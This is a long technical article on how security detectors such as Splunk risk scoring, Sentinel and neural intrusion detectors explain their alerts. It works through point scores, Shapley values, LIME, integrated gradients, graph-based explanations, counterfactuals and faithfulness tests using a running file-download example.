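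Points can also depend on who the person is. Splunk, whose Enterprise Security product uses this kind of scoring, gives the example of multiplying scores by 1.5 for a privileged user who is also an administrator. In the original download case, volume and hour alone add up to 50 points, which is too few for an alert. For such a user they add up to 75, which is enough. The alert then depends on the person's job as well as their behaviour, and an explanation that lists only behaviour would omit the job.

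### Why the last event may matter least

Splunk's risk-based alerting adds up the risk scores that an account or machine collects over time. One of its alerts goes off when the total exceeds 100 within 24 hours. If an account collects 50 points in the morning, 40 at midday and 20 in the evening, the evening event sets off the alert only because it came last. The first two events supplied 90 of the 110 points, so a message that described only the latest event would direct the analyst to the smallest contribution.

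Baseline detectors can behave in a similar way. Elastic, whose software stores and searches logs, divides time into intervals called buckets. According to Elastic's *Anomaly score explanation*, the score for the current bucket also takes account of the previous 11, so a value within its expected range can still receive a high score. This is reasonable because a run of moderately high values can be unusual even when each value alone is not. If the account in the download case fetched 200 files a night, each night would be only 1.3 standard deviations above its mean of 120. But the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of nights, so an average of 200 over 12 independent nights would be 4.6 standard deviations above normal. Elastic marks such results with a cross on its charts so that the analyst knows to look at the earlier buckets too.

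### What commercial products display

Splunk's display for its summed scores contains nearly everything needed for the subtraction test. The top of the timeline shows the account or machine, the total score, the threshold and the number of contributing events. Below that, the timeline lists each event's time, description, score and detection. It shows at most 100 events, and the analyst has to open a search to see the rest. Some events come from Splunk's machine-learning detections, so the total can be exact even when the reason for one of the scores is unclear.

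Version 8.3 introduced a second score, which is harder to take apart. In *Operationalizing Entity Risk Scoring in Splunk Enterprise Security 8.3+*, a Splunk employee writing as 7thdrxn explains that simple sums can keep growing as harmless events accumulate. The new score runs from 0 to 100 and covers seven days. As Splunk describes the calculation, it first adjusts each detection's contribution for how often the detection goes off for this account, how often it goes off across the organisation, and how many of its past alerts were right. It then takes a weighted average of five quantities:

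- the sum of the events' scores
- the highest single score
- the number of events scoring at least 50
- the number of events
- a sum that counts only the highest score from each detection

A single event can affect all five quantities, so subtracting its points no longer gives the score without it. The score can also change because colleagues set off the same detection more often, even if the account's own behaviour stays the same. The product lists the contributing detections and the percentage of the score that comes from each quantity. Those percentages measure contribution, and finding out what was necessary would require running the calculation again. 7thdrxn also describes the score as a "threat probability", but the published formula has no step that matches scores to the share of accounts that proved to be compromised. The simple sum remains in use, and the documentation for version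 8.6 lists the 24-hour threshold rule among those enabled by default.

Elastic shows the actual value, the typical value and the probability, along with an explanation of what affected the score. Its *Advanced concepts for anomaly detection*, from 2026, still lists these explanations as a feature. Elastic reserves scores near 100 for the biggest anomalies so far and lowers old scores when a bigger one arrives, so an analyst who reopens an alert may find a lower score than the one that triggered it. The explanation can also be hard to find. In *ML anomaly detection alert*, a user of Elastic's forum who had received an alert from the "rare hour for a user" detector asked where to see which deviation had caused it.

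Microsoft Sentinel instead uses true-or-false indicators, each with its own comparison group and period. It uses the last 10 days of activity to decide whether an action is uncommon for the user, 180 days to decide whether it is uncommon among the user's peers, and seven days to identify a burst of similar operations.

Customers can build rules from these indicators. In an April 2026 blog post, Microsoft gives a rule for logins to Amazon's cloud that fires only when three of them are present: a country new to the user, a country uncommon in the organisation, and an internet provider new to the organisation. But all three depend on looking up the same internet address, so listing them separately can make one unfamiliar address seem like more evidence than it is. For example, an employee using a new VPN with an exit abroad could trigger all three.

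Sentinel's built-in anomalies are less transparent because machine-learning models produce them. Each comes with a score from 0 to 1 and a list of reasons. In Microsoft's example, a user changed access privileges, and the listed reasons were that the user had never done this before, had never connected from that country and was using software rarely seen in the organisation. Microsoft warns that anomalies "don't map one-to-one to individual features". An analyst can check each reason against the logs, but Sentinel doesn't assign points to the reasons or show which were necessary for the detection. Microsoft also advises against using the scores alone to trigger alerts.

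### What an exact explanation leaves open

An analyst can know exactly why a detector raised an alert and still be misled by its label. Microsoft describes one Sentinel anomaly, "Anomalous Data Transfer from Amazon S3", as unusual "data access or download patterns" in Amazon's file storage. The operations listed for it include PutObject and CopyObject, which upload and copy files, but not GetObject, which downloads them. However, the April blog post illustrates the same anomaly with a burst of GetObject requests. An analyst should check which operation the log recorded before telling anyone that data left the company. The same reference page calls activity outside the baseline "anomalous and therefore suspicious", but it is safer to follow the page's later statement that anomalies don't necessarily indicate "malicious or even suspicious behavior".

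A rule's condition can also depend on labels. One of Splunk's default rules raises an alert when an account's events cover at least three attacker tactics and come from more than four detections within seven days. The tactics come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and whoever wrote each detection chose which tactic to attach. Splunk describes the alert as "Multiple MITRE ATT&CK tactics observed over 7 days", but the logs record only events, not tactics. Each tactic is an interpretation of those events, so the rule can count the tactics correctly even if every interpretation is wrong.

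A correctly stored value can still mislead if it has the wrong heading. SmiKar Software reports that the "Location" field in Burrow used to show the region of the data centre holding a customer's files. One session from an address registered in China appeared as "Location: NAM (North America)". The region was accurate, but an analyst would naturally have taken it for the user's location. The company has since renamed the field and added the country where the user's address is registered.

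The baseline may not reflect what the person should be doing now. Microsoft warns that new administrators naturally trigger "first time" and "uncommon" indicators, and that a migration or the response to an earlier incident can temporarily distort baselines. For example, an explanation may correctly say that an employee did something for the "first time in 180 days" when the employee did it because of a promotion on Monday.

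Comparison groups raise a similar problem. Microsoft ranks a user's peers by shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors, and gives smaller groups more weight. This makes sense for a small project team, but a lawyer and an engineer who share a five-person mailing list for a charity run could also count as close peers, and the engineer's ordinary work would then look odd beside the lawyer's. Sentinel stores the top 20 peers in a table, so an analyst can check who they are before relying on the label "uncommon among peers".

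### Readable detectors and accuracy

Detectors whose reasons are harder to read may catch more attacks or raise fewer false alarms, which is the main argument for using them. Recent comparisons mostly use F1, a score that combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks found and equals 1 when both are perfect.

*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network detector that learns readable rules from harmless traffic. A rule might cover connections with a mean packet length of 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 packets sent. The detector flags any connection that fits none of the rules for the server it contacts. It reached an F1 of at least 0.988 on six public datasets, about the same as detectors trained on labelled attacks. The team also tested methods that extract rules from an opaque detector after training, and the extracted rules gave different results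 from the detector on up to 7.17% of connections. This mismatch cannot occur in IDSForge because it uses its readable rules directly to classify traffic.

An analyst can read any one rule, but one dataset needed 15,850 of them, and nobody is likely to review them all. IDSForge explains an alert by showing which conditions of the nearest rule the connection broke. This explanation is accurate but incomplete, because the connection would also have avoided the alert by fitting any other rule for the same server.

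How well a readable detector performs also depends on how much data it learns from. *DeepWeave* (2026) compares several network detectors trained on different numbers of examples. With 1,000 examples, a decision tree had an F1 of 0.776 against 0.843 for a basic neural network, and wrongly flagged 8.2% of harmless traffic against 2.0%. With 10,000 examples, the tree had the higher F1, at 0.928 against 0.869, and its false alarm rate fell to 0.6%, half that of the neural network. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much like a points system, had an F1 near 0.5 throughout. It also flagged about a third of harmless traffic, so most of its alerts would be useless to a company even though the reasons for them are easy to read.

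Detectors with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how many false alarms analysts have to review. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) tests detectors for internet-connected devices. On a balanced test, a single decision tree had an F1 of 0.981, and XGBoost, which combines many trees and is much harder to read, had 0.984. But the single tree wrongly flagged 0.97% of harmless traffic, compared with 0.23% for random forest, which also combines many trees. On 100,000 harmless events, that means about 970 false alarms instead of 230.

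Some of the apparent advantage of complex detectors may come from how they are tested. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared learned detectors with a list of the program names and file paths seen during training. Across four public datasets, the list matched or beat the learned detectors on key measures. The paper's own more elaborate model clearly improved on the other learned detectors on only one dataset, which had the most complete and varied descriptions of programs. These results are better evidence that the datasets are too easy than that a list is enough, because an intruder could evade the list by giving a program a familiar name and path.

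*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes an intermediate design, the explainable boosting machine, which learns from data how much each feature should add to the score. The contributions are exact, so the subtraction test works as it does for hand-written points. The paper describes the model's accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost and random forest, but this is a general claim, not a result on security data.

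For log data, this evidence supports trying a readable detector first and replacing it only if an opaque one does clearly better on the organisation's own traffic. The comparison should include false alarms as well as F1. Eriksson and Grov argue that a detector with more false alarms can still be the better choice if its alerts are easier to understand. At the false alarm rates in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, though, the single tree would save time only if each of its false alarms took less than about a quarter as long to check. That seems unlikely, because the ten SOC staff whom Eriksson and Grov interviewed saw no advantage in analysis time for either rule-based or machine-learning alerts.

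## Feature attribution for detectors that cannot be read directly

A neural network, or a detector that combines hundreds of decision trees, has no list of points per indicator for an analyst to subtract. But anyone with access to the detector can vary its inputs and see how the score changes. Feature attribution methods do this many times and divide the score among the features, which gives staff a ranked list of indicators.

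Suppose that the detector in the download case is of this kind and has three features: the volume of files (F), the hour (H) and the new address range (N). Explanation software can't simply delete a feature, because the detector needs a value for each one. Instead, it swaps in a value from a reference case, such as an ordinary night on which the account fetched 120 files, at its usual hour, to familiar addresses. Three features allow eight combinations:

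| Features with the night's real values | Detector's output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| F | 0.40 |
| H | 0.15 |
| N | 0.20 |
| F and H | 0.50 |
| F and N | 0.80 |
| H and N | 0.30 |
| F, H and N | 0.91 |

### Shapley values and SHAP

The amount that a feature adds depends on which other features already have their real values. Raising the volume from 120 files to 480 adds 0.30 to the score of an otherwise ordinary night, but 0.61 if the hour and the addresses are already unusual. The Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game, deals with this by averaging over every possible order:

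| Order of switching to real values | F adds | H adds | N adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, H, N | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| F, N, H | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| H, F, N | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| H, N, F | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| N, F, H | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| N, H, F | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The averages sum to 0.81, which is the difference between the night's score of 0.91 and the reference score of 0.10. The general formula for the attribution of feature i, when there are n features, is

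φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the detector's output when only those features have their real values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For volume, the formula gives 1/3 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.35 + 1/6 × 0.60 + 1/3 × 0.61 = 0.46.

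Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on this rule. They proved that, for a given definition of an absent feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions plus the reference score must equal the model's output. An absent feature must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's attribution must not fall.

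The ranked list doesn't show which indicators were necessary for the alert. With the hour set back to normal, the detector returns 0.80, still above the threshold of 0.75, so the hour contributed but wasn't necessary. The volume and the address range were both necessary. In a points system, an analyst could work this out by subtraction, but here subtraction can give the wrong answer. Subtracting the address range's 0.26 from 0.91 leaves 0.65, but the detector returns 0.50 without it. If the threshold were 0.60, an analyst using subtraction would wrongly conclude that the alert would have occurred without the address range.

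The exact calculation also takes much longer as features are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Three features have eight combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Software therefore usually works from a sample of combinations. For detectors made of decision trees, however, a method called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

### LIME

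Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, take a different approach with a method called LIME. It imitates the detector near a single case with a simple formula that adds up weighted features. The software follows these steps:

1. It describes the case as parts that are either present or absent, such as the words of a message.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random.
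3. It runs the detector on every copy.
4. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. It selects a limited number of parts and finds the weights for them that best reproduce the detector's outputs.

In the download case, the eight combinations can serve as the copies. If each feature that goes back to its reference value halves a copy's weight, the best formula gives 0.52 to the volume, 0.32 to the address range and 0.10 to the hour. If all the copies count equally, it gives 0.47, 0.27 and 0.09. The ranking is the same, but the amounts depend on the choice of weighting. The formula is also only approximate. For the night itself, it gives 0.88 with the first weighting and 0.83 with the second, compared with the detector's 0.91. Lundberg and Lee found the one weighting that makes this procedure return Shapley values, and a version of SHAP called Kernel SHAP uses it.

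When there are too many combinations to try, LIME's list also depends on which copies the software happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty. In 2016, an explanation based on 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a detector with 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that no simple sum will fit a detector whose behaviour is complicated even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the result to the user.

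LIME can expose a detector that has learned the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the deciding words, none of which relates to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Similarly, if all of a network detector's training attacks came from one laboratory machine, it could learn to recognise the machine instead of the attacks.

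### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a faster method because software can compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient at the case being explained can be misleading if the score has already levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model whose output is 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, which would make the feature seem almost irrelevant.

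The integrated gradients method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by measuring the gradient all the way from the reference case to the actual one. The software moves every feature from its reference value to its real value at the same time, in small equal steps, and averages the gradient for each feature over the steps. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has moved:

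attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the actual case, x′ is the reference case, F is the detector's output and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path. Between 20 and 300 steps are usually enough to bring the result within 5% of the exact value. The attributions should sum to the difference between the detector's scores for the two cases. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check this and add steps if the sum doesn't match.

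Integrated gradients can't be calculated from the eight outputs in the download case alone, because it also depends on how the detector behaves between those cases, for example at 300 files. If the output changed at a steady rate in each feature between the eight cases, integrated gradients would give the same attributions as the Shapley formula. For other detectors, the two methods can give very different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a reference of zero for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because that input alone limits the output along the whole path. The Shapley formula gives each input half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

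The method doesn't suit detectors made of decision trees, because their output changes in jumps and the gradient between jumps is zero. Yes-or-no features are also awkward, because the path passes through values between yes and no, such as a night on which the address range is half new.

### Unusual compared with what

Much of the research on attribution calls the reference case a "baseline", which is easy to confuse with the baseline period that a detector uses. The choice of reference can change the list completely, even though the detector, the night and the score stay the same:

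| Reference case | Its score | F | H | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account's ordinary night | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| An ordinary night from the same new addresses | 0.20 | 0.605 | 0.105 | 0 |
| An ordinary night shift at the same hour | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.28 |

All three rows are correct. If the company has just moved everyone to a new VPN, the second row is the most useful, because it leaves out a difference that all the colleagues' accounts also show. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is a fault only when someone fails to state the reference or presents the result as the only possible one.

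Most users of SHAP compare the case with a set of past cases instead of a single one, according to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022). *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proved that when the software draws its replacement values from whole past cases, the attribution against the set is the average of the attributions against its members. This average can differ from every one of those attributions. If half the past nights used the old addresses and half used the new ones, the address range gets 0.13, although it gets 0.26 against one half and 0 against the other. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* calls single references perhaps the easiest to understand, but using one requires someone to decide which case is typical.

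An explanation of an anomaly detector's alert has to include what the night was compared with, as with a readable baseline detector, so "Volume: 0.46" isn't enough. The explanation should also use the same comparison group as the detector, or include a note that the group is different. A list that compares the night with those of colleagues can't properly explain an alert from a detector that compares the account with its own past.

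Many anomaly detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and raise an alert when they reproduce something badly. The network detector in *Kitsune* (2018) combines several, each covering a different aspect of the traffic. An autoencoder's errors can serve as a rough explanation, because the features it reproduced worst departed most from the patterns it had learned. In a benchmark by Lanvin (2024), SHAP took 28 seconds to explain one sample from an autoencoder, while ranking the features by their errors took 1.0 milliseconds. A method based on p-values, which measure how rarely normal data produces a value that extreme, took 1.9 milliseconds. A team that receives thousands of alerts a day could run either of the faster methods on all of them, but SHAP at that speed could explain only about 3,000 a day on one machine.

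### Features that move together or act together

Suppose the download detector also receives the number of gigabytes but ignores it, and the file count alone raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40. The attributions depend on how the software fills in an absent feature. If it draws the value independently of the other features, the file count gets 0.30 and the gigabytes get nothing. If it draws the value from past nights that resemble this one in the remaining features, each gets 0.15, because a night with so many gigabytes almost always has many files. The analyst would then see gigabytes listed as an indicator, even though the detector never used them.

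Independent draws can instead produce impossible cases, such as a night with 120 files that fill as much space as 480 usually do. The detector's training data contained nothing like this, so its output may mean little. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) also lists a third way to fill in the values, which follows the causal links between features but requires knowing those links first.

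Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that, for some models with two perfectly correlated features, independent draws and draws that depend on the other features can give attributions that differ by any factor. Dependent draws also need many similar past cases, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found this method highly sensitive to sparse data. Independent draws are probably the better default for alerts, because the analyst wants to know what the detector used. Sarpong and Commey recommend the same default for tree-based detectors, with dependent draws as a supplement where the correlation is meaningful.

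Correlated features can also make one fact look like several, as with the Sentinel indicators that all depend on one address lookup. When Eriksson and Grov showed SHAP results to SOC staff, the three highest-ranked features were a protocol value meaning that nothing follows the packet's header, a "time to live" of 254 and a TCP window of zero. The window is a setting in TCP, the protocol that most connections use to deliver data reliably. A packet with nothing after its header has no TCP part, so the zero is probably what the software stores when there is no window. If so, the first and third features reflect the same fact.

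Interactions between features are a separate problem. In the download case, the volume alone adds 0.30 to the reference score and the address range alone adds 0.10. If the effects were additive, the two together would produce a score of 0.50, but the detector returns 0.80. The extra 0.30 comes from the combination, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between the two features. More than half of the address range's 0.26 therefore depends on the volume. An analyst who reads the list as three separate pieces of evidence will overrate the new addresses on a night when the volume is low. Some versions of the Shapley value list pairs of features separately, so "large volume sent to new addresses" could appear as its own indicator. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions.

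### What an attribution is evidence of

Each of the eight outputs is a recorded fact about the detector. The figure of 0.46 is a derived measure, since anyone with the same software and settings can repeat the arithmetic that produces it from those outputs. The statement "the detector raised the alert mainly because of the volume" is an inference about the detector that depends on the reference case, how absent features are filled in and the choice of method. Different methods often rank the same features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In their view, many of these disagreements arise because the methods address different questions.

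The scale of the importance values can also be unclear. Eriksson and Grov showed staff a table that listed their sum as 8.2, although the detector's output lay between 0 and 1. The figure may be a misprint, or the software may have explained an internal value computed before the final step. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting attributions starts with the model and the exact output being explained, and later includes the reference and the meaning of an absent feature.

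Their survey also lists claims made in published work that attributions don't support without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature caused the prediction. Another is that changing a feature by one unit would change the output by the amount of its attribution. In the download case, it would be a related mistake to divide 0.46 by the 360 extra files and conclude that each file added 0.0013 to the score, because that assumes the detector treated every file alike. A third claim is that a feature with a higher attribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon, which here would be theft.

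An attribution cannot contain information about intent that the features lack. If the volume, hour and addresses are the same, an employee who copies 480 files to sell them and one who backs up a laptop before a trip produce the same attribution. To tell them apart, an analyst needs evidence that the detector didn't use.

### From features back to events

The "time to live" in Eriksson and Grov's table limits how many routers a packet may pass through. A value of 254 usually means that the sender started at 255 and the packet has crossed one router. The value reflects the sender's software and place in the network, but it isn't direct evidence of probing for open ports, which the detector was meant to find. One participant nevertheless welcomed the list because it showed values "I never would have thought of checking". Many of the others wanted to understand the model better than SHAP and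 LIME allowed.

*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) has a similar example. The model sorts alerts by importance. In LIME's explanation of one alert, a "SignatureIDSimilarity" of 0.01 or less counted towards the class "Important". No log contains an entry with that name, so to check the reason, an analyst would have to know what the software compared the alert with and then find those records.

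Simple features, such as the three in the download case, are easy to trace back to log entries. Other features summarise so much traffic that no single event corresponds to them. *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features* (2025) describes a version of *Kitsune*'s features made up of 100 running statistics, calculated over five time windows, in which older packets gradually count for less. If a packet's weight halved every ten seconds, one from half a minute earlier would still have an eighth of its original weight. A high value can therefore direct an analyst only to a stretch of traffic.

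Tracing features back to the logs also shows which ones have no recorded evidence behind them. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a model built for 78 features classified a real attack as harmless because real evidence sources could reliably supply only a handful of them. An attribution for such a case may rank placeholder values alongside real ones, and an analyst could tell them apart only by checking which values lack log entries.

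Some tools do part of this work for the analyst. *SoK* (2022) compared explanation methods on an alert from a neural network that processes sequences of log events. One method, DeepAID, let the analyst inspect the single log event in question along with the model's decision criteria. For network traffic, Wei, Li and colleagues argue in *xNIDS* that there is a gap between what neural detectors output and what staff can act on. Their method accounts for earlier traffic that influenced the decision and for dependencies between features, and it turns the explanation into blocking rules. One example rule in Wei's presentation of *xNIDS* drops connection requests from a particular address for 60 seconds. Wei warns that overly specific rules become overwhelming in number, while overly general ones disrupt normal services. When explanations lead directly to blocking, a mistaken attribution can also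 cut off a harmless machine.

Kumar and Thing (2026) go further with a system called EXP-SEC, described in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. One module isolates the packets or the connection that probably caused the alert. Another calculates attributions for groups of features, and these groups may overlap and differ in importance. In the download case, for example, "files sent to new addresses" could belong to both a volume group and an address group. A final module translates the result into analysts' terms in several stages.

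In tests on leading neural detectors, EXP-SEC did better than xNIDS on measures that account for groups and overlaps, the kind it was designed for, and about as well on conventional single-feature measures. These results do not show whether its output helps analysts make better decisions. The module's selection of packets that "likely" caused the alert is also an inference, so analysts should still be able to open the surrounding traffic.

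### Ranking events in a graph

When a detector's inputs are events, the explanation can rank the events directly. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explanations to KAIROS, a detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph. The nodes are programs, files and network connections, and each link is a logged event, such as a program reading a file. KAIROS predicts the type of each event from what came before and uses the prediction error as the anomaly score. It adds up the errors in 15-minute windows and raises an alert when suspicious windows that involve the same programs or files form a sequence with a high enough total.

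After an alert, PROVEX takes the 25 events with the largest errors in each window and up to 20 suspicious nodes, and applies three existing kinds of method to them. GraphMask looks for a small set of links that is enough to keep the anomaly score high. GNNExplainer does something similar for one event at a time. The third method averages many slightly different selections, because small changes at the start of the calculation could otherwise lead to different lists.

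Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on a public dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency, using an attack on one computer on 6 April 2018. Of 118,635 events, 10,833 had errors above the threshold, far too many to read. PROVEX ranked highest the link in which the web server program, nginx, started a command shell called bash. When the links that GNNExplainer selected were removed, the model's probability fell by 0.82, and when only those links were kept, it fell by 0.15. Dhanuka and Rastogi also removed single links and ran the detector again:

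| Link removed | Importance | Change in anomaly score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx starts bash | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| bash to a file in the temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| bash to an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Remote login service to a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler to a temporary file | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

Each of the top three links was necessary for the alert. Their reductions add up to 171%, so they can't be separate shares of the score. The links depend on one another, and removing one probably also lowers what the others contribute to the score. Removing the first link also creates an odd history in which the shell is active although nothing started it.

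Each explanation took one to five seconds per event, depending on the method, but one run took about 30 seconds when it had to use the main processor instead of a graphics card. At three to five seconds each, explaining 25 events one after another would take one to two minutes. That is acceptable for investigating a serious alert but too slow for first triage. The evidence covers one attack on one computer, and Dhanuka and Rastogi have not yet tested whether the explanations help analysts.

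PROVEX also produced plausible explanations for false alarms. In one window after the attack, KAIROS flagged rare but harmless maintenance activity, and PROVEX correctly listed the links that had made it look unusual. An analyst might recognise the maintenance from this list, or might take the list as support for the alert. Role labels can also mislead. Dhanuka and Rastogi's sample report gives the link to the outside address the role "Exfiltration", but the ranking method calculated only the link's importance. Neither the importance score nor the existence of a connection shows that the shell sent out stolen data.

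### The smallest change that would have prevented the alert

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have kept the detector from raising the alert. In the Austrian credit case, the EU's Court of Justice suggested that this kind of information might be enough. In the download case, the score would have fallen to 0.50 with a familiar address range, or to 0.30 with an ordinary volume. Either change would have prevented the alert, but changing the time to a normal hour would not have.

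The explanation is more useful if it gives the exact point where the result changes. Suppose that, with the hour and addresses unchanged, the score rises steadily from 0.30 at 120 files to 0.91 at 480. Each file then adds about 0.0017, and the score drops below the threshold at 385 files. "The detector would not have raised the alert for 385 files" is easier to understand than an attribution of 0.46, and an engineer can check it by running the detector once.

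Deciding which change is the smallest is harder. Ninety-five fewer files is about 1.6 standard deviations for this account, but a switch to a familiar address range can't be measured in standard deviations. Designers have to choose how to compare the two, so it is safer to show the analyst the smallest sufficient change for each feature. The changed case should also be possible, so if it has fewer files, it should have fewer gigabytes to match.

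Analysts can use these alternatives to decide what to check first, such as who owns the new address range. But the figure of 385 describes only how the detector behaves, and taking that many files could still be theft. An employee who learns the figure also knows how many files to take without raising an alert. A company may therefore prefer to tell the employee which indicator triggered the alert but keep the exact number within the security team, although the EU's rules on explanations may limit how much it can withhold.

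## Checking whether an attribution matches the detector

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the detector computed. Analysts can't check this by asking whether the indicators seem plausible, because plausibility depends on what the analysts know about attacks, and the detector may have learned something else.

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, used LIME and integrated gradients to explain why a neural network flagged a piece of code as unsafe. The code copied 100 characters into a space meant for 50. LIME gave weight to the copying command, where the flaw is, and counted an earlier command that filled in the source text as evidence against a flaw. Integrated gradients gave weight to the earlier command. Most programmers would find LIME's explanation more convincing, but only because they know where the flaw is,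 and the network may have responded to something else.

A list of features that looks odd can also accurately reflect what the detector used. For several harmless Android apps, the explanations listed the touchscreen, an entry in the phone's launcher and permission to use the internet. Malicious apps often have these features too, and Warnecke and colleagues concluded that the malware detector had learned a quirk of its training data. An analyst who dismissed the list would have missed this fault in the detector.

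### Removing features and running the detector again

The most direct test sets the top-ranked features back to their reference values and runs the detector again. If the list is faithful, the score should fall sharply. In the download case, the outputs are already available:

| Feature set back | New score | Fall from 0.91 | Shapley value | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (F) | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | No |
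| New address range (N) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | No |
| Hour (H) | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.09 | Yes |

The drops in score rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values, so the ranking passes. The sizes differ because removing either the volume or the address range removes their entire joint effect, which the Shapley formula splits between them.

A tester can also remove features one after another, starting at the top of the list. With the Shapley ranking, the score falls to 0.30, then 0.15, then 0.10. If an explanation instead ranked the hour first, the address range second and the volume last, removing features in that order would lower the score more slowly, to 0.80, then 0.40, then 0.10. An analyst might well believe that explanation anyway, because 02:10 is a strange time to work.

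Warnecke and colleagues ran this test on four neural networks used to detect malware or flaws in code. They summarised each method by the average height of its curve, where lower is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.43, LIME 0.58 and SHAP 0.82. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, scored 0.45.

Testers can also measure faithfulness by comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which both involve rerunning the detector with some features removed. Comprehensiveness is how far the detector's score falls when the tester removes the features listed in the explanation, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only those features, so lower is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that these two measures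 can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Duplicate features are one way this can happen. Suppose a detector starts at 0.10, adds 0.60 if either the file count or the number of gigabytes is high, and adds 0.20 for an unusual hour. A night that meets all three conditions scores 0.90.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency | Score without it | Comprehensiveness |
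|---|---|---|---|---|
| File count | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hour | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The file count is the better explanation by sufficiency, but the hour is better by comprehensiveness, because the gigabytes still trigger the same increase when the file count is removed. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine the measure. An analyst who wants to know which finding, if innocent, would cancel the alert needs a removal test, but the tester should remove duplicate features together.

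### The objection that removal creates impossible cases

Removing the file count alone can create the impossible night from the previous section, with 120 files but the data volume of 480. The score might then fall because the case is strange, not because the file count is important. This problem is common in network data. For example, a connection's average packet can't be larger than its largest one, but software that replaces one feature at a time can easily produce a case where it is.

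*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called Remove and Retrain, which retrains the model without the top-ranked features and measures how much worse it performs. Because the new model was trained without those features, inputs that lack them are no longer unlike its training data. But it is a different model, so its results can't establish why the original raised a particular alert. Krishna and colleagues also point out that users often have no access to the model.

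Another response is to use only altered cases that could actually occur. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) wrote down rules that network data must obey and used them to control the cases on which explanation methods run the detector. They prove that if two detectors give the same answers on every case that obeys the rules, a method confined to those cases will explain both identically. A method that also uses cases that break the rules may explain the two differently, even though they give the same answers on all valid traffic.

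They tested this on four public datasets with three kinds of detector, giving 12 comparisons for LIME. Controlling the cases flipped the sign of LIME's faithfulness in five of the 12. For the neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62.

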